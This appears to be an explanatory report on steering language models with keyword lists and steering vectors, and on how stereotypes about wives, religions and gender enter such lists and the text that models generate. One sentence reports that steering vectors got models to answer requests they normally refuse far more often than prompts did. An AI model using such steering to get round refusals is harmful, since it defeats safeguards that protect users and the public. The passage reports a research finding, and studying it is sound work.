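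The strength of the steering matters at least as much as the list. Dathathri and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 in most tests. In their examples for the science list, a text that opens with "The potato" stays an ordinary food text at 0.005 and mentions researchers at 0.01. At 0.05 it breaks down and repeats the word "experiment". Stopping the adjustments after 20 tokens reduced this problem.

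PPLM also cannot distinguish between senses of a listed word, so its attribute score counts "space" the same way in a text about seating as in one about astronauts. With the space list and the opening "The pizza", GPT-2 wrote about a restaurant with plenty of seating space and then repeated "space" until the sentence became incoherent. In another text, it described starfish as stars in the inner solar system.

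The score also favors listed words that are already likely. Because of the sum inside the logarithm, the push on a listed word's logit is proportional to that word's current probability, so a word 50 times as likely as another gets 50 times the push. ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* tested this with a list containing "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance". The last three suit a text about machine learning, but most of the generated texts were about sport. When the researchers multiplied the rarer words' probabilities by larger weights inside the sum, the texts became more technical. In a list for "wife", everyday words such as "house" and "kids" could likewise have much more influence than "anniversary".

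The same researchers found PPLM generally hard to use. With the original settings, only one of three potato texts contained a military word. After they tuned the settings, all three did, but the military content had no real connection to potatoes. A list of 50 machine-learning terms produced vaguely technical text. The opening sentence "The model is trained on the Iris dataset" worked better without any list. These were small tests that the researchers judged by reading the texts, but they suggest that an ordinary prompt can work better than a word list when the topic is narrow.

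### Turning up the parts that promote a keyword

PPLM computes a new adjustment for every token. *FreeCtrl* instead identifies in advance the parts of the model that already promote each keyword. It uses the feedforward layers, which sit between the layers that combine information from different tokens. Each feedforward layer contains a set of fixed vectors. For a given text, the layer multiplies each vector by a weight and adds up the results. GPT-2 medium has 24 such layers with 4,096 vectors each, or 98,304 vectors in total.

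To find out what each of the 98,304 vectors does, the program sets its weight to 50, an extremely high value, and records which tokens become likely. For each keyword, it then keeps the vectors that gave that word the highest probability. For example, vector 4,020 in layer 21 promotes "champion", and vector 573 in layer 17 promotes "football". Together, the vectors for all the sports keywords form what *FreeCtrl* calls a control center. The results were much the same across 35 prompts, so the search doesn't have to be repeated for each text.

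Choosing the weights is harder. A weight of 5 produced good texts about sports but poor, narrow ones about politics, while a weight of 1 was too weak to produce political content. The program therefore adjusts the weight as the model writes. After each token, it compares the text so far with the keywords, again using cosine similarity, and divides the result by the average for the other attributes to get a score. If the score is below a threshold, the program increases the weight. Once the score is high enough, it sets the added weight to zero so that the model continues unaided. At the end, it discards any text that is still below the threshold.

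In tests on GPT-2 medium, automatic classifiers judged 96.5% of the texts to be on the right topic and 97.7% to have the right sentiment. The best competing method, which needs training on labelled examples, reached 95.9% and 97.1%. PPLM scored 70.6% and 80.0%, but this version steers with a trained classifier instead of a word list. These figures can't be compared with the 51.7% from Dathathri and colleagues, who used human raters and other topics.

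In ablation tests on topics, removing the final discarding step lowered the score from 96.5% to 92.1%, so some of the success comes from throwing away failures. A constant weight gave 81.0% when set to 0.5 and 93.4% when set to 1.5, but the higher weight made the text less fluent and less varied. Even at normal settings, the texts had a less varied vocabulary than those of most competitors, though raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, largely fixed this.

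Each of these vectors affects the whole vocabulary. Turning up the vector for "champion" also raises the other words it promotes, but *FreeCtrl* selects vectors only by their effect on the keywords. A vector that strongly promotes "wife" might also promote "husband" or "housework", and the selection method would not detect this.

### Making a steering vector from clue lists

AutoLexSteer turns its paired clue lists, such as those for "bank" and "treasury", into one new direction. Wang and colleagues compute it from the model's activations at the last token of each list, in one chosen layer:

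vector = average of (activations for the "bank" list − activations for the "treasury" list)

In a simplified model with only two activations, the "bank" lists might average (5, 2) and the "treasury" lists (5, −1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (0, 3). The first number, which could stand for "about money", becomes zero because it is the same for both kinds of list. As the model writes, the program multiplies the vector by a strength setting and adds the result to the activations in the same layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Wang and colleagues chose layer 11 and a strength of 1.7.

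Researchers subtracted one average from another to control generated images before they did so with text. According to *AxBench* (2025), Larsen and colleagues first used the method in 2016 to extract visual attributes for steering an image generator.

Wang and colleagues tested the vectors on unfinished sentences of three kinds. "She needed a place to deposit her paycheck and update her balance at the" already points to "bank". "The government moved public reserves to the" points to "treasury", so the vector has to change the answer. The rest have nothing to do with either word, and the vector should leave them alone. GPT-4o rated how far each continuation had shifted towards the target, from 0 for no shift to 2 for a clear one. These are the averages over 15 target words for Llama-3.1-8B:

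| Sentence points to | AutoLexSteer | Baseline from word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| the target word | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| the neighbouring word | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| something unrelated | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The baseline subtracts the two words' own embeddings (the vectors the model looks up when it first reads them) and uses no clue lists. It also reduced fluency more than the clue lists did. For the sentence about public reserves, the baseline produced "bank of the river, away from the rising flood". The clue lists produced "bank for safekeeping", because clues such as "teller" and "deposit" specify the financial sense of "bank", which the word alone doesn't.

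The score of 1.28 is impressive next to the baseline, but the test isn't demanding because the model tends to write the target word after these sentences anyway. The score of 0.66 is more informative because it covers cases where the model would otherwise have written the neighbouring word. The average shift in those cases was less than partial. Concrete targets scored higher than abstract ones, with 0.88 for "bank" and 0.44 for "ambiguity". In 87% of 200 sampled texts, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human raters about whether there had been any shift.

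A vector made from a single neighbour is also narrow. The one for "treasury" and "bank" often failed when the model was about to write "lender". Averaging the vectors from five neighbours raised the first two scores to 1.46 and 0.79. The averaged vector also worked on related words that Wang and colleagues had left out when building it, though somewhat less well, with a score of 0.59. For example, it turned the held-out word "remorse" into "guilt".

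A smaller experiment on behaviour is probably the most relevant result for relationship roles. Wang and colleagues tested their honesty vector on leading claims from users, where an honest answer would correct the user. The honesty score rose from 0.39 to 1.54 out of 2, while a vector built from multiple-choice answers, using other researchers' method, reached 1.24. On harmless prompts, where there was nothing to correct, the score rose only from 0.12 to 0.30. The lists contained words about honesty, but they changed how the model treated the user rather than how often it mentioned honesty. Clue lists that include "dutiful" might likewise make a wife in a story act dutifully without the word appearing.

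### Putting the keywords in the prompt

A user can also write the keywords into the prompt, without adding a bonus or changing an activation. The keywords then influence every later token through the same process as any other words in the prompt. The user can ask for more or less emphasis, but can't set it with a number like λ.

Few studies have tested keyword lists directly. Pascual and colleagues trained GPT-2 on stories that each began with five keywords from the text. When they gave it new keywords in the same format, it used 72% of them. K2T used 100%, which is guaranteed when it forces in missing keywords. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models would follow such a list.

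Prompts generally do well on models trained to follow instructions. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compared prompts with ordinary steering vectors on 16 attributes, including languages, humour and formality. Averaged over nine models, prompts scored higher on 13 of the attributes. For humour, prompts scored 83.9 out of 100 and vectors scored 61.5. The vectors were much better at getting models to answer requests they would normally refuse, scoring 77.7 against 8.4. This comparison did not involve keyword lists, but it helps explain why prompts did so badly in An and colleagues' test, which used base models that had never learned to follow instructions.

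For a stylistic attribute on a modern chat model, a prompt is a sensible first choice. The other methods are more useful when the user needs to adjust the strength of the effect or wants something the model resists. A prompt also makes stereotypes easier to spot, because anyone can see a word like "dutiful" in a prompt but not in a vector.

### Words that nobody put on the list

Dathathri and colleagues noticed that when PPLM raised the probability of the listed words, related words that were not on the list also became more likely. In one text steered with the science list, the model had already begun to write about science, using "question" and "philosophers", before it used the first listed word, "laws".

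PPLM shifts the model's representation of the text so far, which the model uses to score every word in its vocabulary. The stored activations contain no separate number for "laws" that PPLM could change on its own, so a shift that makes "laws" and "theory" likelier will usually make other words from similar texts likelier too. A logit bonus, by contrast, raises only the scores of the listed words at the step where the program applies it.

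Yang and Klein measured the difference with the new word lists they had built from the words nearest to PPLM's. None of the steering methods had these words as targets. They counted how many different ones appeared in each text of 80 tokens:

| Method | New related words per text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 0.22 |
| Fixed logit bonus | 0.14 |
| PPLM | 0.48 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 |

PPLM roughly doubled the number of related words, while the fixed bonus reduced it. The counts are low partly because the new lists are short and include odd entries like "pants" for law, so the real spread is probably wider than these numbers show.

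FUDGE, Yang and Klein's own method, goes beyond its list for a different reason. They trained a small program on ten million GPT-2 texts to predict whether a given word will appear later in a text. FUDGE favours tokens that make the listed words more likely to appear at some point, not just at the next step. With the space list, it wrote about "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" is not on the list, but it leads naturally to "Earth", which is. Human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and found FUDGE's slightly more fluent. The method that went furthest beyond its list also worked best, at least in this comparison.

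The low figure for the fixed bonus doesn't show that bonuses avoid the problem, because the model in that test often repeated the listed words, which left little room for anything else. With a gentler bonus, the model might write "wedding" once and then continue as texts about weddings usually do. The bonus would directly raise the probability of only that word, but the word would be part of the context for everything after it.

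A keyword list can bring specific details into the text that aren't on the list. PPLM's military list has words such as "bomb", "soldier" and "troops", and names no country. Yet in the examples that Dathathri and colleagues printed, the text that opens with "The potato" goes on to describe a suicide bombing outside the Iranian embassy in Tehran, and the one that opens with "The lake" describes American special forces fighting the Taliban. GPT-2 added the references to Iran and Afghanistan, presumably because the news it was trained on often mentioned soldiers and bombs together with those countries. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

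A list for "wife" could have the same effect. Someone could remove "cooking" and "dutiful" and keep only "married", "spouse" and "wedding", which are all easy to defend. If the model has learned to connect those words with a woman who cooks for her husband, PPLM or any other method that acts on the model's internal state could still make "cooking" more likely. None of these experiments steered towards a family role, so the size of the effect is unknown. But checking the words on a list is not enough to predict its effect, because part of that effect comes from associations the model already has.

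## How do stereotypes get into a list?

Stereotyped words can come from the people who choose them, older lists, the formulas that filter candidate words, and language models that write lists. Much of the evidence about people and older lists comes from research on measuring bias, which also depends on word lists.

### Where people get their words

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 widely cited papers. Researchers use seed lists to measure bias, not to steer a model. For example, they might compare a list of words for women with a list of words for housework to see how close the two are in a set of word embeddings. Antoniak and Mimno sorted the sources of the words into seven types. Some papers used several types, so the paper counts add up to more than 18.

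| Source of the words | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The texts under study | 7 | unintended words stay in unless somebody removes them |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 | the words may not suit the new texts |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | researchers may trust the words without checking them |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 | the researchers have biases of their own |
| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 | earlier checks may not hold for a new use |
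| Crowd workers | 2 | popular stereotypes get in |
| Population statistics, such as a census | 2 | the data are mostly American and the categories crude |

In a 2016 paper, Fast, Chen and Bernstein presented word lists that they had asked crowd workers to check for words that didn't belong. Their list for domestic work has 41 words. Most are predictable, such as "laundry", "vacuum" and "dishwasher". It also includes "mom" and "mum", but not "dad". Their list for ugliness includes "fat", "wrinkled", "bald", "hairy" and "crippled".

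When a housework list includes "mom", a researcher using it to measure whether a newspaper links women with housework would get a higher score partly because the list already contains a word for a woman, which makes the argument circular. If the same list were used to control generated text, the effect would be more direct, since the program would make mothers more likely to appear in any text about housework. Similarly, a list for "ugly" that includes "fat" and "wrinkled" would tend to make an ugly character fat and old.

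Crowd workers can recognise a stereotype when asked to, as they did with "sewing" and "carpentry" for Bolukbasi and colleagues. Fast and colleagues instead asked workers whether a word belonged to a category, and "mom" seems to belong with housework to anyone who pictures a mother doing it. The people who check a list may therefore approve a stereotype because nobody has asked them to look for one.

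Limiting the lists to words that are female or male by definition doesn't fully solve the problem. Antoniak and Mimno reprint part of a matched pair of such lists from Zhao and colleagues (2018), which pair "spinster" with "bachelor" and "governesses" with "governors". "Spinster" is far less flattering than "bachelor", and a governess teaches a family's children while a governor runs a state. A program that used these as control lists would change the characters' status along with their gender.

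A list of words for a mood can also reflect a view of family life. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues used a seed list for "unpleasant" that includes "divorce" alongside "murder", "vomit" and "prison". If the same list were used to make stories gloomy, divorce would be more likely to appear in them, even though some wives welcome it.

Words that carry stereotypes are hard to remove once a list is in use. Antoniak and Mimno found some lists only in program code, and for more than one project they found sources that contradicted each other. In one case, they couldn't find the full list. They also noticed that researchers often used a list simply because an earlier paper had.

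### One control list in detail

PPLM's religion list is worth examining because its purpose is control rather than measurement. Few of its words look objectionable, and the bias is mostly in the words it omits.

The list includes "Father", "Patriarch", "God" and "Priest" but not "Mother", "Matriarch", "Goddess" or "Priestess". "Nun" is the only word on it that means a woman by definition. This imbalance can reasonably be defended, because "Father" probably stands for God or for a Catholic priest, and many religions reserve their highest offices for men, so texts about religion do mention more men. But as with "cooking" for wives, the program applies an average to every text, including one about a woman who leads a congregation.

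The list also represents religions unevenly. It names Christianity and includes "Bible", "Gospel", "Church", "Cathedral", "Parish", "Bishop" and many other Christian words. For Judaism it has "Torah" and "Hebrew". It doesn't name Islam, and it leaves out "Muslim", "Quran" and "Imam". The only words specific to Islam are "Mosque" and "Sharia", which reduce the religion to a building and a body of law. Whoever first chose the words for the website that Dathathri and colleagues used presumably knew Christianity best.

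Any one of these words probably has little effect, because PPLM favours listed words that are already likely, and the religion list has many common ones, such as "life", "love" and "question". PPLM can also use words outside its list, so it can still produce a text about Muslims or somebody's mother. None of the published tests of PPLM measured whether its religious texts favour men or Christians.

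Extending the list automatically would fill some of these gaps but create new problems. Besides "Mother", the list of nearest words for scoring religious texts gained "Muhammad", "Masjid" (an Arabic word for a mosque), "Mary" and "Prostitute". There is no record of which entry produced "Prostitute", but it is one of the few words for women on the new list, along with "Mother" and "Mary".

### A filter that rewards differences

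A formula can select stereotypes even if nobody involved holds them. *FreeCtrl* removes a candidate word if it is less similar to its own attribute than it is, on average, to the rival attributes. This works well enough for topics. Sports and politics have little in common, so a word that fits sports better than politics is usually about sports.

Wives and husbands have almost everything in common. If they are the only two attributes, the score for "wife" becomes a simple ratio:

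G(z) = similarity of z to "wife" ÷ similarity of z to "husband"

The similarities below are invented. *FreeCtrl* reports no experiment with family roles, so the example is an inference from the formula.

| Candidate | Similarity to "wife" | Similarity to "husband" | G for "wife" | G for "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marriage | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.97, removed | 1.03, kept |
| anniversary | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98, removed | 1.02, kept |
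| woman | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.25, kept | 0.80, removed |
| cooking | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.36, kept | 0.73, removed |
| breadwinner | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.77, removed | 1.29, kept |

The filter removes "marriage" from the list for "wife" and keeps "cooking", although "marriage" is almost twice as similar to "wife". "Cooking" even scores higher than the defining word "woman". "Marriage" stays on the list for "husband" because of a difference of 0.02, which could easily be an accident of the embeddings.

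This would happen with any pair of roles whose definitions overlap so much. A word that applies equally to wives and husbands scores about 1, however relevant it is. To score well above 1, a word has to distinguish wives from husbands, and only words about gender or beliefs about gender do that reliably. Few words simply mean being a woman, so a list for "wife" with hundreds of words, as is usual in *FreeCtrl*, would have to consist largely of stereotypes and words that scored high by chance.

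How much this would happen depends on the embeddings. If "cooking" were equally close to both roles, it would score 1, like any other shared word. But word embeddings carry gender stereotypes, so a gap in this direction is plausible.

Choosing different rivals can bring a good word back to the list but doesn't remove a stereotyped one. Suppose the user adds "boss" as a third attribute, with a similarity of 0.15 to "marriage" and 0.12 to "cooking". The score of "marriage" rises to 0.58 × 2 ÷ 0.75, or 1.55, so it returns to the list for "wife". The score of the stereotyped word, "cooking", also rises, to 0.30 × 2 ÷ 0.34, or 1.76, so it stays on the list.

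### Clues that separate a wife from a husband

AutoLexSteer could produce the same result because its distinguishing clues also depend on differences. For "wife" and "husband", GPT-4o could start with "woman" and "bride". After that, the clues most likely to make a player guess "wife" rather than "husband" are stereotypes.

None of AutoLexSteer's four filters screens for stereotypes. The test of whether the model to be steered can distinguish the two lists could even favour them, since a model that strongly associates wives with cooking would more easily separate a list containing "cooking" from one containing "breadwinner".

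GPT-4o's own check is the most likely to catch the problem. It tests whether each distinguishing clue fits only one of the two words, and husbands cook too, so a strict judge would reject "cooking". But the clue lists that Wang and colleagues print suggest that GPT-4o isn't that strict. "Appointment" and "outpatient" passed as clues that fit "clinic" but not "hospital", although hospitals have both. "Surgery" passed as a clue for "hospital" only, though some clinics operate on people. GPT-4o seems to accept a clue if it is more typical of one word than of the other. This is harmless for "clinic" and "hospital", but a belief that something is typical of wives and not of husbands is more or less a stereotype.

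### The associations of the model that writes the list

Whether GPT-4o would suggest "cooking" depends on what it associates with wives. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that their developers had trained to avoid offensive answers. They adapted a psychological test that measures which ideas people connect by how quickly they press keys to sort words. Models have no comparable reaction times, so the researchers gave them a list of words and had them write one of two names or groups after each. A prompt might offer "Julia" and "Ben" for words such as "wedding" and "office".

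They scored each answer from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every word went to the stereotyped side. In one test, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". "Girl" got five of the seven arts subjects, including literature and music, as well as biology and chemistry. "Boy" got the other five sciences, as well as philosophy and history. The score is the share of the girl's subjects that were arts, plus the share of the boy's subjects that were sciences, minus one:

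5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. The models tended to associate women with the home, the humanities and words that suggest little power. The larger models generally showed more bias than the smallest ones. Some prompts used family words such as "aunt" and "grandpa" to stand for women and men, though "wife" wasn't among the main examples.

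The same models can look unbiased when asked directly. GPT-4 rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people. On questions that invite a guess based on a stereotype, 98% of the time it correctly answered that it didn't have enough information. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) describes a similar gap in seven models. They showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they matched negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". A model that gives a sensible answer when asked whether wives should do the cooking may therefore still include cooking in its keyword list for "wife".

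Bai and colleagues also found that the models refused about 20% of requests to make a decision about people but never refused a word association task, so a request for keywords is unlikely to trigger a refusal. When the researchers had GPT-4 review its own answers, it mostly failed to identify the bias. GPT-4o may therefore miss bias when it checks its own clues in AutoLexSteer. GPT-4o is a later model, but Bai and colleagues found similar biases in it.

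The third result is that GPT-4 made more biased decisions when it had to choose between two people than when it judged one person alone. When asked separately whether female students should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time. A prompt for words that fit a wife but not a husband is also a comparison. Asking for words about a wife alone might produce fewer stereotypes, though Bai and colleagues tested decisions, not keyword lists.

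The test makes the model choose one name for each word, so a model with only a slight preference for Julia over Ben could give her every wedding word and reach the maximum score. A high score therefore shows that a bias is consistent but not that it is strong. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing the scores directly with those from the human test.

### Reasoning before answering

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier and answered without reasoning through the problem first. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test on newer models, with and without a reasoning step. They used 15 of the stereotypes and ran each test 50 times.

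| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning removed most of the measured bias for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and almost none for Google's and Meta's. The OpenAI comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because Apsel and Jones only switched a setting.

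The size of the drop also depended on the stereotype. The link between women and family, and between men and careers, had the second-largest drop of the 15. "Cooking" and "breadwinner" belong to this stereotype, so the result is encouraging for a list for "wife". Reasoning made almost no difference to stereotypes about weight or skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest that words like "fat" and "dark" have many uses unrelated to people, which may make the stereotype harder to recognise. A model that reasons could leave "cooking" off a list for "wife" and still put "fat" on a list for "ugly".

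Apsel and Jones also tested associations unrelated to social groups. The word "cause", for example, is neutral but often appears near words for bad things, such as damage or illness. Reasoning didn't weaken these associations. Apsel and Jones think the models may be applying values learned in training, which would explain why only socially sensitive associations changed. They add that a model might score better on this test while its biases appear elsewhere.

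An earlier experiment by Kaneko and colleagues (2024) comes closer to sorting words for a list. They gave models lists that mixed words gendered by definition with words gendered only by stereotype, and had them count the feminine or masculine ones. Models that reasoned step by step were less likely to count a stereotyped word as gendered. Someone would need to make the same distinction to keep "woman" on a list for "wife" and remove "cooking".

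### What models say when nobody offers a choice

People who ask a model for keywords usually ask what comes to mind, rather than giving it two names to choose from. Psychologists call this free association. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave three models about 12,000 cue words and asked for the first three words that each model associated with the cue, repeating this 100 times per cue. The cues came from an existing study of people, so the models' answers can be compared with human ones.

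The models differed greatly in how varied their answers were.

| Who answered | Different responses | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 3.1 million |
| Llama 3 | 105,367 | 3.3 million |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 3.3 million |
| Haiku | 15,275 | 3.4 million |

Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave about an eighth as many different responses as people did. Some of the human variety is noise, such as the response "accidentally pressed enter". Still, a keyword list from a model like Haiku would probably contain the most typical associations and few unusual ones. For a role, the model could list the same few traits each time, even if none of them were offensive, so asking it again might not help much.

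Free associations can carry gender even when the cue isn't about a person. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) compares responses to abstract words, such as "justice," with responses to concrete words, which name things people can see and touch, such as "rock." In existing free-association data, both people and models gave more masculine responses to abstract cues and more feminine responses to concrete ones, even though the task didn't mention gender.

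Guilbeault and Desikan found the same pattern when they used 12 language models to measure the associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most feminine tenth of the terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. Among single words, the pattern remained after they excluded nouns for people and explicitly gendered words.

The correlation between a word's concreteness and its gender association was weak, averaging −0.17, so concreteness accounts for only about 3% of the variation in gender association. That is little help in predicting the association of any particular keyword, but it could bias a list of several hundred. A list for "boss" might lean masculine because it contains many abstract words, such as "authority" and "strategy", and a list for "wife" might lean towards kitchens and laundry partly because these are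 concrete. Guilbeault and Desikan didn't study keyword lists, so this remains a guess. If it is right, removing obvious stereotypes one at a time would miss part of the bias, because no single word would look wrong.

### Stereotypes that belong on the list

Some lists should include stereotypes. A novelist parodying a 1950s television wife needs "apron" and "dutiful", and researchers who study bias need such words too. In one pair of seed lists, which Antoniak and Mimno reprint, Manzini and colleagues (2019) gave "criminal" and "homeless" as roles for Black people and "manager" and "executive" as roles for white people, because they wanted to measure those racist associations. Bai and colleagues argue that a model with no biased associations at all might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

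Antoniak and Mimno accept that researchers may include stereotyped terms on purpose, but say this "should be a conscious decision by each researcher". They also want researchers to define the concept that a list stands for. The definition matters most when someone else uses the list. "Dutiful" is a good keyword for "a wife in a 1950s sitcom" but not for "wife". If a novelist writes the sitcom list as a joke and saves it as "wife", the next person to use it can't tell how it began.

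## Do the stereotypes reach the text that models produce?

Researchers could test whether stereotypes in a keyword list reach the generated text by changing only the list. They could have one model write several hundred stories about a wife, with the same prompt, control method and control strength. One batch would use no list, a second would use "married", "spouse" and "anniversary", and a third would add "cooking" and "dutiful". They would then compare how the three batches portray wives. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this.

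Studies of keyword control usually measure whether the keywords appear. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024) reports the share of keywords that a model used and the share of texts that contained all of them. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) also measures fluency and similarity to reference texts. A story could score well on all of these measures and still contain a stereotype, such as a dutiful wife who cooks all day.

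Two older experiments did measure gender in controlled text, but they controlled it with codes that a model had learned in training instead of keyword lists. In *Queens are Powerful too* (2019), changing such a code changed how gendered the generated dialogue was. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) describes separate codes for the gender of the speaker, the listener and the person being discussed. The codes for the person being discussed produced many more gendered words than the others. A reply can address a woman without containing "she" or "woman", so counting gendered words misses part of the effect.

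The closest evidence on stereotypes comes from experiments that put traits, genders or family roles into prompts.

### Traits that bring in men or women

In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked five models for short stories simple enough for a three-year-old. Some prompts gave no further instructions. Others required the story to be about humans and follow one, two or six attributes, such as "Gossiping, Neglectful, Leadership, Assertiveness, Logic, Bad Ending". This resembles putting a keyword list in a prompt, but the model had to express the attributes, not necessarily use the words.

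The 28 attributes were 25 traits and three kinds of ending. Based on psychological research, Masoudian and colleagues labelled 12 as stereotypically feminine, including "caring" and "gossiping", and 12 as stereotypically masculine, including "reckless" and "leadership". The other four were neutral. No prompt specified whether the characters should be male or female.

The models wrote about 148,000 usable stories. A program then searched the stories for 14,255 gendered words and names, and subtracted the female share from the male share. This gap is 0 if male and female words are equally common and 1 if all the gendered words are male. GPT-4o's gap of 0.432 without attributes means about 72% of the gendered words were male. In the table, the R1 models are smaller versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

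| Model | No attribute | One | Two | Six | Masculine minus feminine (one attribute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | −0.057 | 0.175 | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| R1-32B | 0.426 | 0.234 | 0.143 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
| R1-70B | 0.386 | 0.150 | 0.095 | 0.176 | 0.369 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.468 | 0.281 | 0.295 | 0.370 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4o | 0.432 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.286 | 0.303 |

The last column is the most useful because it compares prompts that differed only in the attribute. It is derived from the separate figures that Masoudian and colleagues give for masculine and feminine attributes. For GPT-4o, the male share of gendered words was about 15 percentage points higher with a masculine attribute than with a feminine one. For R1-70B, the difference was about 18 points. For R1-7B, the share hardly changed, but the model was also poor at following the instructions. Its stories scored 2.9 out of 5 for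 expressing the requested attribute, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4o's.

In four of the models, adding any attribute seemed to reduce the male skew, but this result is less certain. The prompts without attributes didn't ask for a story about humans, so some of those stories may have been about animals. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) found in *Neutrality Bites* that when models give a talking animal a gender, it is nearly always male. The published averages are also inconsistent. For R1-70B, the gap was 0.236 lower with one attribute than with none, but feminine attributes reportedly lowered it by only 0.225 and masculine ones raised it by 0.144. The four neutral attributes are too few to explain the difference. The comparison between masculine and feminine attributes avoids both problems because the baseline cancels out.

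Results varied a lot between attributes. Masoudian and colleagues checked how often a story's gap moved in the direction that the psychological research predicted. For GPT-4o, it did so in 95% of the stories for "reckless" and 87% for "empathetic", but only 31% for "assertiveness". The average over all models and gendered attributes was 60.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. "Self-sacrificing", perhaps the nearest feminine attribute to "dutiful", averaged 46%, which suggests that a word stereotypically associated with women doesn't always lead a model to write about women.

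Two feminine attributes generally lowered the gap more than one did, and a feminine and a masculine attribute largely cancelled out. Positive attributes also shifted the gap toward female characters. When all the attributes in a prompt were negative, masculine ones raised the gap by 0.25 on average, but when all were positive, even masculine ones lowered it by 0.10. Someone who replaces the unpleasant words on a list with pleasant ones may therefore accidentally change the characters' gender.

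These counts don't show which character has the trait. In one story that R1-7B wrote for "gossiping", a little girl and her big brother share a secret and agree that it was good gossip. Both children gossip, but counting gendered words only measures how often each one is mentioned.

The results are more relevant to a list for "spouse" than to one for "wife", because "wife" already specifies gender. If the list for "spouse" contains "caring" and "supportive", a model may well write about wives more often than husbands, even though neither adjective refers to gender.

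### Writing to women and to men

For "wife", it matters more whether naming a gender changes the rest of the text. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 requests for persuasive writing. Half were for messages to one person, such as a partner, sibling or boss, and half for political arguments. Each request had two versions that differed only in the word "female" or "male", as in "my female coworker" and "my male coworker".

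Thirteen models wrote the messages. GPT-4o then compared the two versions on 19 qualities, including warmth, politeness and directness, on a scale from −3 to 3. It judged each pair twice, in both orders, in case its scores favored whichever text came first.

All 13 models wrote differently to women than to men, and the differences were mostly the same across models. Messages to women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional and to focus more on the relationship, while messages to men were more direct and practical. For example, when Llama 3.3 invited a sibling to learn a language, it wrote to a brother about careers and to a sister about "quality time". Pauli and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5 mini in 15 other languages and found much the same pattern.

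They also counted words in the messages from Llama 3.3. These are some of the largest differences, from 150 messages to women and 150 to men:

| Word | To women | To men |
|---|---|---|
| home | 18 | 7 |
| dear | 12 | 1 |
| wonderful | 12 | 3 |
| support | 23 | 15 |
| experience | 35 | 49 |
| hey | 16 | 32 |
| bro | 0 | 7 |

The requests were otherwise the same, so "home" came from what Llama 3.3 associates with writing to a woman. But the counts are small, and at most 18 of the 150 messages to women contained the word. Pauli and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary for the words with the largest differences, so some of those differences are probably due to chance. "Dear" is also less affectionate than it looks. In one printed example, the message to a female teacher opens with "Dear teacher", while the one to a male teacher ends with "sir".

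The differences were larger in the political arguments. Llama 3.3 used "child" 31 times for women and 4 times for men, and "family" 62 times for women and 32 for men. It used "innovation" 27 times for men and 2 times for women, and "freedom" 35 times for men and 14 for women.

The direction of these differences seems reliable. A different judge model ranked them similarly, and replacing words like "woman" with neutral ones hardly changed GPT-4o's scores. Human readers also found the texts for women warmer overall and the texts for men more practical, though they often disagreed about individual pairs. The size of the differences is harder to assess, because GPT-4o was instructed to avoid a score of zero where possible, so it would tend to score even nearly identical texts as slightly different.

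Eighteen of the message requests were for partners and 15 for bosses, but Pauli and colleagues don't report the results by relationship. A model may write quite differently to a female boss than to a female partner.

### When a model's keywords don't match its stories

The keywords a model gives for a group may reveal little about the stories it would write about that group. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked three now-old models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2) for both keywords and stories about seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people.

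First, they asked the models for words that describe how society sees each group, and asked 97 people the same question. For nonbinary people, the most frequent human answers were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak". GPT-3.5 gave much more positive words: "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". The models also rated the groups higher than people did for warmth and competence, on a scale from 1 to 5.

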